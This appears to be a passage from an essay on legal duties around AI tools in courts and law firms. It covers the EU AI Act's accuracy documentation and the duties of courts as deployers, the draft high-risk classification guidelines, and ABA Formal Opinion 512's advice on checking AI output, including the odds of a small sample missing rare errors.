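Providers must at least explain in their documentation why their metrics suit the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that most providers are allowed to assess their own compliance, and expect the official technical standard on accuracy to leave the hard choices to providers. That standard isn't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for the Act, on quality management. No rule obliges providers to measure pair accuracy,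 so a court that buys a tool would do well to ask for it.

Courts will have their own duties as users under *Article 26* in the European Commission's edition. They must have competent people oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A failed test on the kind of clause the court deals with every day could plausibly be such a reason.

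The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that drafts judgments and one that analyses the facts of a case to suggest which laws apply and how. It gives keyword search as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

Two of the tools that the draft leaves out of the high-risk group can change punctuation. One transcribes court hearings and inserts the punctuation itself. The other proofreads judgments "without changing the content", but removing a comma for style may change the content unintentionally, so a court should compare the proofread file with the original before it issues the judgment.

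The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that lawyers' own tools also fall outside the court category, because lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. For benefits and insurance, the list covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and systems that price life and health insurance. It doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on claims, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to a tool that decides whether a car policy covers a GPS, although its mistakes would directly cost the policyholder money.

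American lawyers have professional duties instead. In July 2024, the American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers should understand what an AI tool can and can't do. The opinion also said that how much of the tool's output they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate may not need to review every contract by hand.

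That advice is reasonable for common mistakes, but a small set of ordinary contracts is a poor test for rare ones. If one contract in twenty contains a decisive difference, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including no such contract. A lawyer who wants to rely on such a sample should add some minimal pairs to it.
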